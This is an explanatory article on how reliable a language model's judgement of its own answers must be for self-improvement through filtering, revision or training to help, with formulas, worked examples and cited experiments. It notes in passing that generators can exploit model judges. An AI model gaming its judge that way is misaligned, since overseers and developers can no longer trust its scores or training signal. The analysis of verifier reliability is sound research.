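# How good must a model's judgement of its own work be for self-improvement to help?

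## What does it mean for a model to improve by judging its own work?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to respond to questions and instructions. If someone asks it the same question twice, it may give one right answer and one wrong one. Self-improvement tries to exploit this variation. The model writes several answers, something judges them, and the judgement determines which answers are used, either for the reply that the user sees or in the next round of the model's training.

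The older way to improve a model is to pay people to write good answers or rank the model's own. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, suggest looking for alternatives because expert labels are expensive and because a model that is about as good as the people labelling its work may not learn much from their labels. Without those people, improvement depends on whatever replaces them. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that every branch of the field is limited by how reliably the replacement can tell better work from worse.

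### The loop

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into three steps: generation, verification and update. The generator is the model that produces answers. The judge, which many papers call the "verifier", is whatever assesses those answers. It may be the same model, another model or an ordinary program.

Take a bakery that packs 17 boxes with 24 rolls in each, and ask a model how many rolls that makes.

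1. The generator answers four times: 408, 398, 408 and 384. The correct number is 408. In the second answer the model split the product into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, and the 58 should have been 68. In the fourth it counted 16 boxes.
2. The judge reads the four solutions. If it does its job, it accepts both solutions that end in 408 and rejects the other two.
3. Something happens because of the judgement. The program might show the user 408, or the developers might train the model on the two accepted solutions, so that it writes 408 more often in future.

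The second step can fail. The judge might miss the error in 17 × 4 and accept 398, or it might reject a sound solution because the layout looks odd.

Each step has a condition, according to Song and colleagues. The generator's answers must differ in quality, since a model that wrote the same thing every time would leave nothing to pick from. The judge's judgements must carry information about which answers are good. If the third step is training, the trained model must come to resemble the selected answers. A higher test score after training does not prove that the judging helped, because training can raise the score merely by teaching the model the output format that the test expects.

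The first condition usually holds, and the room for improvement can be large. Hazy Research's *Weaver* (2025) drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The first answer was right 42.9% of the time (pass@1), and at least one of the hundred was right 82.8% of the time (pass@100). Choosing the most common answer raised accuracy only to 45.5%. Some of that 82.8% must be luck, because the questions are multiple-choice and a hundred guesses can easily cover the few options. Even so, a judge that could recognise the right answers could raise accuracy substantially.

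### What a judgement looks like

The simplest form of judgement is a verdict, which only accepts or rejects an answer. A score rates how good the answer is, so the judge might give the first bakery solution nine out of ten and the second one three. In a comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers. Song and colleagues ran such comparisons as a knockout tournament, eliminating the loser of each pair until one answer was left. A critique is a written explanation of what is wrong and where, for instance that 17 × 4 is 68 and not 58. The judge in *What Is Missing* (2026) writes a critique describing what the answer has left out.

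Some of these forms can be converted into others. Setting a pass mark turns a score into a verdict. Song and colleagues turned a verdict into a score by asking a model to label an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect" and using the probability it gave to "Correct". But a verdict can't be turned back into a critique. A bare "reject" on 398 shows that something is wrong, but the generator still has to find the 58 by itself.

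### What the judgement is for

The simplest use of a model's judgement is choosing an answer. The program draws several, and the judge picks the one the user sees. In revising, the model gets its own answer back, perhaps with a critique, and writes a new version. Chen and colleagues trace the routine of generating, critiquing and revising to two systems of 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion. Neither choosing nor revising changes the model itself. For this reason *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of models that handle images as well as text, calls revision "self-refinement" and keeps "self-improvement" for changes to the model, though most of the literature uses the terms more loosely.

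The other two uses do change the model. Developers can select training data by sampling many answers and training the model on those the judge accepts. This is called rejection sampling, a name also used for filtering answers for output. In an early example, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the model writes out its reasoning, and the developers keep the reasoning that reaches the known right answer, train the model on it and repeat. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), one model writes four answers to each prompt, scores them out of five, and is then trained on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

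In reinforcement learning the judgement becomes a reward, and training makes rewarded answers more likely and unrewarded ones less likely. Song and colleagues describe this and rejection sampling with a single formula. Write p(y) for the probability that the model gives answer y, and s(y) for the judge's score. The update aims at a new model with

p_new(y) ∝ p(y) × w(s(y)),

where w turns a score into a weight, and the sign ∝ means that the products are rescaled so that they add up to one. In rejection sampling the weight is 1 at or above the pass mark and 0 below it. In the common form of reinforcement learning that penalises the model for drifting away from its earlier self, the weight is exp(s/β), and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the bakery model gives 408 half the time, and the judge scores 408 as 1 and everything else as 0. Perfect rejection sampling would bring the share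 of 408 to 100%. Reinforcement learning with β = 1 makes each right answer weigh about 2.72 times as much as a wrong one, and the share of 408 goes from 50% to 73%. With β = 0.5 it goes to 88%.

The formula includes the judge's score but not whether the answer is correct, so a high score for 398 makes that answer more likely even if it is wrong. A mistake in choosing or revising produces one bad reply, while a mistake in training stays in the model and can affect every later answer, including those it trains on next.

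### Where the judge gets its information

"Self" is a loose word here. Yang and colleagues allow a self-improving system to include outside teacher models, verifiers and reward models, as long as it runs without people once started. The word can therefore obscure how much information comes from outside the model. STaR used an answer key as the judge, so every round of training brought in facts that the model had not supplied.

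On the bakery question, a calculator gives the model new information, while rereading its own solution only gives it another chance to use what it already knew. Chen and colleagues rank sources of judgement by reliability. Proof checkers come first because they do not accept false proofs. Next come tests that run a piece of code, which are dependable for what they cover but never cover everything. Learned judges, including language models, rank lower, and a model's own confidence, or the agreement among its own answers, ranks lowest. Chen and colleagues report that the strongest cases of self-improvement use sources near the top of this order. They call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, which seems appropriate given how mixed the literature is.

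When one model does both jobs, one prompt tells it to solve the problem, and a second gives it the solution to assess. For training, *What Is Missing* compares a fixed judge, which is a frozen copy of the model from the start, with a moving judge, which is the copy currently in training. The moving judge may improve along with the generator, but the standard then changes while the generator is being trained to meet it. In *RLSR* (2025), Qwen 2.5 7B generated integration problems and solved them, with a frozen copy of itself providing the rewards. Its performance rose by 8% and then levelled off. The paper attributes the plateau to the frozen judge, which is plausible, but the experiment did not include an improving judge for comparison.

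Few systems improve through their own judgement without any outside guidance. Before Yuan and colleagues let their model reward itself, they trained it on 3,200 examples written by people and 1,630 sample assessments that agreed with human rankings. So "by the same model alone" describes only where the judgements come from during the loop, and the model may have learned to judge from human data.

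### Must the judge be perfect, or only have an edge?

One view is that a flawed judge passes its flaws on to the generator, because the loop counts whatever the judge prefers as an improvement. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *who evaluates the evaluator*, argue that a self-improving system can get only as good as the test that scores it. They work with programs that edit their own code and keep the higher-scoring versions. When they held the evaluation fixed, a long search stalled because the evaluation could not distinguish between the strong candidates. Chen and colleagues worry that when the same model generates and judges, it tends to make the same mistakes in both roles, so it is most likely to approve the errors it would have made itself.

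If the loop needed a perfect judge, it would probably fail. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats a self-improving system as a program that proposes changes to itself, with an automatic gate that accepts or refuses each change. It proves that no gate that always finishes its work can accept every improvement and refuse every other change across all possible programs. The proof uses self-referential programs built to defeat the gate, and it doesn't show how often a gate would be wrong on a specific task, such as the one with rolls and boxes. Judges used in practice also have more ordinary flaws. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests check a limited number of cases, labels contain errors, and generators can exploit model judges.

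On the other view, self-improvement can work with an imperfect judge. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) starts from the observation that models are often better at checking answers than at producing them, and connects this to the idea in computer science that finding a solution can take far more work than verifying one. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) gives direct evidence that a noisy judge can help. In its experiment, a second model learned arithmetic from 10 million answers produced by a small first model, 50 times the size of the first model's training set. Without checking, the second model did worse than the first, but a perfect checker nearly doubled its accuracy. The second model overtook the first when checking quality reached about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is random selection and 1 is perfect. However, the checker was a program that had the correct solutions, with noise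 added on purpose. A model judging its own work doesn't have those solutions, and its errors may not resemble added noise.

It is disputed whether models are better at judging their own answers than at producing them. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) reports tests in which models were not reliably better at picking out their good answers than at producing good ones, and were often worse.

It also matters what the judge is better than. The claim that a model checks better than it generates compares the judge with the generator. Song and colleagues instead use the term "better-than-random verifier", which compares the judge with random guessing. A judge can meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

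### A hundred answers

Suppose a generator answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A judge, who cannot see which ones they are, accepts or rejects each answer.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right answers | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, here 72 of 90, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 2 of 10, or 20%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, here 72 of 74, or about 97%. Unlike the two rates, precision depends on the share of judged answers that are right. Given 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, a judge with the same rates would accept 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so its precision would be 80%.

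Youden's index is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which here is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The statistician W. J. Youden proposed it in 1950 for diagnostic tests, and Rad and colleagues apply it to training language models. A perfect judge has an index of 1. An index of 0 means the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdict carries no information about correctness. A judge with a negative index accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

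Judges with the same index can have quite different characters. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which collects error rates from many experiments, gives figures for AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical solutions. It accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, for an index of about 0.59. That nearly matches the judge in the table, though AceMath is much the stricter of the two. (The wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.)

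The judge in the table correctly accepts 72 answers and correctly rejects 8, so it is right 80 times out of 100. The generator is right 90 times, so the judge makes twice as many errors. But a judge that accepted all 100 answers would also be right 90 times, and its index would be 0. Can the judge in the table still help this generator improve, even though it is less accurate?

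## How good must the judge be when it chooses among answers?

Keeping only the answers that the judge in the table accepts raises accuracy from 90% to about 97%. Eighteen of the judge's twenty mistakes are rejections of right answers, which do little harm if the program can run the generator again. Only the two wrong answers it accepts lower the quality of the answers kept.

### The condition for filtering

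Write p for the generator's accuracy, t for the judge's true-positive rate and f for its false-positive rate. Right answers make up a share p of what the generator writes, and the judge accepts a share t of them, so pt of all answers are both right and accepted. By the same reasoning, (1 − p)f of all answers are wrong and accepted. Accuracy after filtering is the right part of what the judge accepted:

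accuracy after filtering = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Subtracting p, the accuracy without a judge, gives the gain:

gain = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The denominator is the share of answers that the judge accepts, which is positive as long as it accepts any. In the numerator, p(1 − p) is positive unless the generator is always right or always wrong. So the sign of the gain depends only on t − f, which is Youden's index. Filtering helps if the judge is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, and hurts if it is less likely to. For the values in the table, the gain is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.74, or about 7 percentage points.

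In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the same expression for repeated attempts at a single question, and point out that accuracy stays at p when the judge's verdict is independent of correctness. The generator's accuracy affects the size of the gain, but the judge never has to be more accurate than the generator. Even a judge that accepts 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones would raise a generator's accuracy from 90% to nearly 92%.

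The formula assumes that the program can keep asking until the judge accepts something. On average this takes 1/(pt + (1 − p)f) attempts, as Dorner and colleagues show, or about 1.35 for a question with the rates in the table. If the program has to stop after a fixed number of attempts, a useful judge can do harm. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of submitting a right answer after N attempts, counting it as a failure if the judge accepts none of them:

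success = accuracy after filtering × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where s is the share of answers that the judge accepts. Suppose every question had the rates in the table. One attempt would then succeed 72% of the time, well below the 90% that the generator reaches with no judge at all. Two attempts would bring success to 91% and three to 96%.

Iyengar found the same problem in data from a software agent working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. The agent resolved 32.5% of the issues with one attempt at each. When a language model also had to approve the attempt, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and the agent had nothing to replace them with. A simple remedy is to submit the last attempt if the judge has accepted none. With the rates in the table, success then returns to 90% for one attempt and is about 95% for two.

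### Three meanings of "better than it generates"

Whether a model's verdicts are right more often than its answers is a poor test of whether its judging helps, though this could be what people mean when they say that a model must judge better than it generates. The test compares the share of right verdicts, pt + (1 − p)(1 − f), with p. The table already shows that a judge can fail this test and still be useful. A useless judge can also pass it. If a generator is right 30% of the time and a judge accepts a random tenth of its answers, 66% of the judge's verdicts are right, because most of the answers are wrong and it rejects nearly everything. But the answers it accepts are no more likely to be right than the ones it rejects.

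| Generator's accuracy | Judge | Right verdicts | Right answers among those accepted |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 90% | accepts 80% of right answers, 20% of wrong ones | 80% | 97% |
| 90% | accepts everything | 90% | 90% |
| 30% | accepts a random 10% | 66% | 30% |

The examples are invented, but the problem also arises with real models. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and concluded that how accurately a model judges answers does not reliably predict how much it will improve another model's answers, or its own. They propose measuring "verifier gain", the judge's precision minus the generator's accuracy. For the table, this is 97.3 − 90, or 7.3 points.

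Verifier gain belongs to another meaning of the phrase, that the answers a judge selects are better than the answers the generator gives on average. Song and colleagues define the generation-verification gap in this way. Let J be a model's average quality over all questions, which is simply its accuracy if answers are either right or wrong. Then

gap = J(generator after reweighting by the judge) − J(generator).

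The reweighting happens separately for each question, using the formula for p_new in the previous section. A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, and its remaining errors are probably hard to spot, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. For each question, they divide the gain by the difference between the best possible quality and the generator's average quality, then average the results over all questions. If every question had the rates in the table, the gap would be 7.3 points and the relative gap 73%, because the judge would remove 7.3 of the 10 points of error.

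The gap is worth measuring, but a positive gap does not explain why selection works. The gap is the improvement from selection, so selection helps by definition when the gap is positive. The gap is a little more informative about training, because Song and colleagues show that the new model's accuracy rises by at least the gap minus whatever part of that improvement the training fails to pass on.

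Easy checking might well cause a positive generation-verification gap in this sense, but whether it does is a separate question that needs its own evidence. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) reward a model for agreeing with the most common of its own answers. They expect this to provide a useful training signal as long as the majority vote has a positive gap at each step. They also describe a positive gap as meaning that right answers are hard to produce but easy to check. Song and colleagues are more careful and say only that a gap is likely when checking is easier.

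The remaining meaning is that the judge is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, or t > f. This does not depend on the generator's success rate. It is the condition for filtering to work, and the "better-than-random verifier" of the previous section is a judge that meets it.

Song and colleagues state a more general version. If the weight that the judge gives to an answer is positively correlated with the answer's quality on every question, the gap must be positive. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, this is the same condition as t > f, because the covariance between acceptance and correctness works out as p(1 − p)(t − f), the top of the fraction for the gain. The algebra extends to scores as well. On any one question,

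gain = covariance of weight and quality / average weight.

So the condition also applies to the ideal reinforcement-learning update, whose weight is exp(s/β). Dorner and colleagues say that this update becomes rejection sampling as the penalty β shrinks to zero. Actual reinforcement learning is more complicated because it has to estimate the update from a limited number of noisy rewards.

"On every question" is a strong requirement. When a majority vote was the judge on the bakery question, it accepted every right answer and no wrong one, because half of the answers were 408 and no wrong answer appeared as often. But if 30% of the answers to another question are right and 50% agree on the same wrong number, the vote accepts none of the right answers and five-sevenths of the wrong ones, for a Youden's index of about −0.71. A majority vote may still raise average accuracy if questions like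 the bakery's are more common, so Song and colleagues' condition is sufficient for a gain but not necessary.

A judge that consistently prefers wrong answers can also be useful, because someone who knew about the preference could reverse it. Song and colleagues suggest tuning the weights on a small set of questions with known answers, which would reveal such a judge. Without known answers, nobody could tell whether to follow the judge's preferences or reverse them.

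### How large the gain is

Meeting the condition guarantees some improvement, but it may be tiny. Its size is easier to see in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Filtering multiplies the generator's odds by t/f. In the table, the odds start at 9 to 1 and t/f is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so filtering raises them to 36 to 1.

Two judges with the same Youden's index can therefore produce very different results. AceMath-7B-RM, the strict mathematical judge from the previous section, has almost the same index as the judge in the table, but its t/f is about 30. If a generator is right half the time, 80% of the answers accepted by the judge in the table would be correct, compared with about 97% for AceMath, assuming its error rates carried over. AceMath would require 3.2 attempts per accepted answer instead of 2, but when choosing among answers, the higher accuracy is usually worth the extra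 attempts.

A judge's error rates depend partly on the generator, so they can change when the generator does. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using the original tests as the judge and a longer set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A better model probably makes subtler mistakes, so a judge that was strict enough for its predecessor may miss many of them.

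Asking more judges can lower t/f. Iyengar used the recorded verdicts of eight language models on answers to mathematics problems and GPQA questions to compare a single verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such verdicts. On the mathematics problems, the majority accepted 95.5% of right answers instead of 93.1%, but it also accepted 53.4% of wrong answers instead of 50.7%. The second increase was proportionally larger, so t/f fell slightly. The judges shared many of their mistakes, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. On GPQA, the majority accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the nine verdicts added 4.8 points of accuracy when the generator wrote 64 answers per question.

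If the judge gives scores, the developer can also change t/f by moving the pass mark. A higher mark lowers both rates, and the ROC curve plots t against f for all possible marks. Dorner and colleagues prove that the curve's strict end, where the judge accepts almost nothing, determines how accurate filtering can become with unlimited attempts. Picking the highest-scoring of N answers, known as best-of-N, approaches the same limit as N grows, though under mild assumptions it needs more attempts than filtering to reach a given accuracy. The strict end of the curve is hard to predict from the lenient end. In one of their examples, two judges produced nearly the same accuracy on a grade-school mathematics question when the number of attempts was small, but their accuracies diverged widely as the number grew.

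Best-of-N submits the highest-scoring answer, so a few wrong answers with very high scores can greatly reduce its accuracy, even when the score separates right from wrong answers well overall. Iyengar tested it with the combined score that Hazy Research built for *Weaver*. On mathematics problems it reached 86–93%, compared with about 81% for choosing randomly among the answers that a judge accepted. On GPQA it reached only about 43%, while using a single judge's verdicts gave 46–49%.

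### Choosing between two answers

A judge that compares answers has a different pair of outcomes, but the reasoning is similar. Let the generator write two independent answers to a question, and let c be the chance that the judge picks the right one when exactly one is right. The judge can't affect the result if both are right, which happens with probability p², or if both are wrong. One is right and the other wrong with probability 2p(1 − p). So

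accuracy after comparing = p² + 2p(1 − p)c,

and subtracting p leaves

gain = p(1 − p)(2c − 1).

The gain is positive when c is above one half, so again the judge can be less accurate at choosing than the generator is at answering and still help. If the generator is right 90% of the time and the judge picks correctly 60% of the time, accuracy rises by 1.8 points. A judge that always prefers the first answer it sees has c = 0.5 if the order is random, so it leaves accuracy unchanged.

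*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) estimates separately, for each problem, how often a model generates a right answer and how often it picks the right answer when comparing it with a wrong one (c). It leaves out problems on which the initial answers were all right or all wrong, because c can't be measured without both kinds of answer.

Repeating the comparison as a knockout tournament increases the gain. With p = 0.5 and c = 0.7, one round gives 60% accuracy, and a second round between the winners of two such pairs gives almost 70% if c stays the same. But the judge has already misjudged any wrong answer that wins its first comparison, and is more likely to misjudge it again. When Song and colleagues ran such tournaments, the improvement generally shrank with each round, which they attribute to answers surviving because of the judge's errors.

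### A judge that only recognises easy questions

These formulas all apply to a single question. Researchers often calculate t and f from a whole dataset instead, as in the table of 100 answers, and the result can be badly misleading.

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The generator answers easy questions correctly 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time. The judge can only tell easy questions from hard ones. It accepts 90% of answers to easy questions and 10% of answers to hard ones, whether the answers are right or wrong.

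| | Right and accepted | All right | Wrong and accepted | All wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 answers to easy questions | 405 | 450 | 45 | 50 |
| 500 answers to hard questions | 5 | 50 | 45 | 450 |
| Total | 410 | 500 | 90 | 500 |

Over the whole set, the judge accepts 82% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones, which looks even better than the judge in the table of 100 answers. Its accepted answers are right 82% of the time, compared with 50% before filtering. Yet on each question it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate (t equals f). If the program asks every question repeatedly until the judge accepts an answer, accuracy stays at 90% on the easy questions and 10% on the hard ones, for an average of 50%. The apparent gain of 32 points came entirely from dropping hard questions.

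Lu and colleagues' verifier gain would be 32 points here because they calculate precision over a whole dataset, while Song and colleagues' gap would be zero because they reweight the answers to each question separately. Lu and colleagues checked their measure against resampling. They tested every pairing of 12 models as generator and judge, including each model with itself. The generator had up to ten attempts, and they kept the last one if the judge accepted none. Verifier gain predicted which pairs would improve most, and was a better predictor with ten attempts than with three. That makes it a reasonable way to rank judges, but it could correlate well with the actual improvement and still consistently overstate it.

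The same doubt applies to the table of 100 answers. About 97% of the 74 accepted answers are right, but whether the program could reach 97% on all 100 questions depends on how the generator answers the other 26 when asked again. If the generator always gave the same answer to the same question, asking again would not help.

Two research groups have used examples like this one to criticise standard ways of evaluating a model's confidence. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and reports those numbers as its confidence. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right, but it doesn't help choose between two answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues,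 2026) uses the AUROC, the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. In its two-question example, the AUROC is 0.9 for all the answers together but 0.5, no better than chance, for each question alone.

Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore count only pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, and measure how often the right one gets the higher confidence. Apart from ties, this is the c in the previous formulas. They compared four ways of obtaining a model's confidence, which they used to weight a vote among its answers. Asking for a plain 0 or 1 gave the best calibration but the smallest benefit, and the right answer got the higher confidence in only 52.2% of pairs. The probability the model assigned to "1" was less well calibrated, but it was higher for the right answer in 62.3% of pairs and saved the most computation.

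Real judges seem to fall somewhere between the invented one and a judge that is equally good on every question. For a language model that assessed the software agent's repairs, Iyengar found only a small difference between the AUROC over all issues together (0.79) and the AUROC within issues (0.75). The error was more serious on GPQA, where he predicted from pooled error rates that using nine verdicts instead of one would add 10.0 points with 64 answers per question. The actual gain was 4.8 points. Zhou and colleagues studied the certainty with which a model chooses each word or part of a word. Across five models and four measures of certainty, it was always better at identifying which questions the model could answer than which answers to a given question were right. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, certainty was close to useless for telling right answers to the same question from wrong ones.

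Recognising difficulty is still useful, because a system could refuse hard questions or pass them to a stronger model. Zhou and colleagues used certainty early in an answer to decide how many more answers to generate, and certainty near the end to weight the votes. Compared with a majority vote among 256 answers, their method generated 82.4% less text and raised accuracy slightly, from 78.7% to 79.5%. The gain was mostly in efficiency, as one would expect from a signal about difficulty.

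### Hard questions

Even if the judge meets the condition on every question, the answers it selects may still be mostly wrong. Suppose the generator gets a question right once in a hundred attempts, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the judge accepts 9 of the 10 right answers and 99 of the 990 wrong ones, so only 9 of the 108 accepted answers, or about 8%, are right.

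An answer chosen by this judge is eight times as likely to be right, but it is still wrong eleven times out of twelve. More attempts don't help much. A hundred attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one right answer, which a perfect judge would find, but this judge's success rate would stay near 8% because most of the answers it chooses from would still be wrong. Iyengar describes a milder case in existing data. Given enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer on 98% of a set of mathematics problems, but majority voting never chose the right answer on much more than 43% of them.

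Because the odds start at 1 to 99, the judge would need t/f = 99 for even half of the accepted answers to be right. If it accepted 90% of right answers, it could accept fewer than 1% of wrong ones. For 90% accuracy, it could accept only about one wrong answer in a thousand. The view that a judge must be nearly perfect is therefore partly true for hard questions, because the judge must accept very few wrong answers. It could reject half of the right answers and still be useful, as long as it accepted proportionally fewer wrong ones and the program could make more attempts.

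Combining judges is one way to make selection stricter. Requiring two judges with these rates to agree would raise accuracy from 8% to 45% if their mistakes were independent. That is doubtful, because many wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of Iyengar's eight judges. Still, Song and colleagues found that keeping only answers that passed several different checks usually increased the gain.

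If the selected answers become training data, developers also have to decide how many to use. In a simulation in *Beyond Model Collapse*, data selected by a perfect judge worked as well as clean data at every dataset size. With one of the weaker judges, a model trained on about 10,000 selected examples did better than models trained on more.

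## Does the same condition hold when the model revises an answer?

A filter that rejects a right answer mostly wastes an attempt, because the generator can produce another answer. In revision, the model rewrites the rejected answer. In the simplest version, the user gets the rewrite without anything checking it, so a right answer may be replaced by a wrong one.

In the table of 100 answers, the judge accepted 74, of which 72 were right, and rejected 26, of which 18 were right. If the model rewrites those 26, accuracy rises only if more than 18 of the rewrites (about 69%) are right. If only 60% are right, accuracy falls from 90% to 87.6% (72 + 15.6 right answers out of 100). Using the same judge as a filter, which keeps only the accepted answers, raised accuracy to about 97%.

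### What the rewrites have to achieve

As shares of everything the generator writes, the judge rejects p(1 − t) right answers and (1 − p)(1 − f) wrong ones. Accuracy rises if the share of rewrites that are right is greater than

p(1 − t) / (p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)),

which is the share of rejected answers that were already right. A better generator makes this harder to achieve, because it leaves fewer errors for the judge to find while the judge goes on rejecting a fifth of the right answers. For 100 answers and the judge in the table:

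| Generator's accuracy | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Rewrites that must be right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 75% | 15 | 20 | 43% |
| 90% | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 95% | 19 | 4 | 83% |

A strict judge is often better for filtering but usually worse for revision. If the generator is right 90% of the time and the judge has the error rates of AceMath-7B-RM, the strict mathematical judge, 78% of the rewrites would have to be right for revision to break even. A lenient judge that accepted 98% of right answers and 39.2% of wrong ones would have the same Youden's index, but only 23% of the rewrites would have to be right.

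There is a special case in which the filtering condition returns. Suppose that on every question a rewrite is exactly as likely to be right as a first answer. Then

gain = p × (share rejected) − p(1 − t) = p(1 − p)(t − f),

which is positive whenever t > f. With the rates in the table, the gain is 5.4 points. The strict judge and the lenient one would also produce equal gains, because only Youden's index matters.

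But judges tend to reject answers to hard questions, where a second attempt is also likely to fail. The invented judge that could only tell easy questions from hard ones rejected 500 answers, of which 90 were right. If the generator answered those questions again, it would get 90 right again, so accuracy would not improve. The formula would have predicted a gain of 16 points from the judge's overall rates.

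Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) provide a real version of the table in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*. They used LLaMA-2-13B-chat, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They trained one copy of the model to judge answers and another to criticise and rewrite them. For comparison, they used GPT-4 as the judge. Before revision, 491 of LLaMA's answers were right and 828 were wrong.

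| Judge | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Copy of the model | 24 | 229 | 18 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | 75 | 760 | 107 | 52 |

GPT-4 wrongly rejected three times as many right answers as the model's own judge did, but it found so many more errors that the net gain was 55 answers instead of 3. Both gains were far below what the formula for the special case would give. The generator was right 37% of the time, but only 16% of the rewrites that GPT-4 asked for were right. If 37% of those rewrites had been right, the gain would have been about 236 answers. Even when Zhang and colleagues used the answer key to pick out the wrong answers, the model corrected only 14% of them. A perfect judge can stop a model from spoiling right answers, but the model must still be able to solve the problem to correct a wrong one.

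### Repairs and spoiled answers

In many experiments there is no separate verdict. The program asks the model to review its answer and write a final one, and the model may leave the answer as it was. Researchers can still count how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Call the share of wrong answers that revision makes right the repair rate, and the share of right answers that it makes wrong the spoil rate. Then

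gain = (1 − p) × repair rate − p × spoil rate.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives a break-even condition for revision. If a model's initial accuracy is p, revision raises it only when the repair rate (the share of wrong answers corrected) is more than p/(1 − p) times the spoil rate (the share of right answers made wrong). That multiple is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. A model that is right 95% of the time therefore can't gain from revision if it spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers, even if it repairs every error.

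Two results in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) show how much starting accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, both corrected 35% of their errors. The small model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the large one only 5.4%. Yet the small model's accuracy rose by 25.5 points and the large one's fell by 1.1, because they started at about 17% and 89% respectively.

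The gain of 25.5 points may overstate how much the small model's reasoning improved. An accuracy of 17% is suspiciously low for grade-school problems, and Zhang counts an answer as wrong if the scoring program can't find it in the text. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates changes to an answer's content from changes that only make it readable to the scoring program. It attributes most of the apparent effect of self-correction in models of up to 12 billion parameters to these format changes.

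A better generator may also have a lower repair rate, since the errors it still makes are probably harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy repaired 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 repaired 26.8% and a Claude model 29.1%. Revision would therefore lower the DeepSeek model's accuracy if it spoiled more than about 1% of its right answers. The model made few errors, so its exact repair rate and this limit are uncertain.

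Finding an error and fixing it are separate steps, and either can fail. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) therefore splits the repair rate into the chance that a checker flags a wrong claim and the chance that the model then corrects it. If the checker flags the claim without supplying the correct value, the model has almost no chance of correcting an obscure fact it never learned, so better detection doesn't improve accuracy. A model that rewrites everything can also fix errors it didn't detect. The Claude model in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* detected only 10.1% of its errors but repaired 29.1%, presumably because a rewrite is also a second attempt at the problem.

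### The dispute over self-correction

Researchers call self-correction "intrinsic" when the model gets no outside information about its answer. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) made the idea popular. It uses separate prompts to have an existing model, without further training, write an answer, give feedback on it and revise it. The program repeats the feedback and revision steps until it meets a stopping condition. Examples include making a chatbot's reply more engaging and making code more efficient.

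Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that earlier gains on reasoning problems, including those of Reflexion, came from using the correct labels to decide when to stop. The loop ended if the answer was already right, so the spoil rate was zero and every repair counted as a gain. They ran the procedure with and without the labels on tests including CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

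| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with correct labels | Revised once, without labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% |
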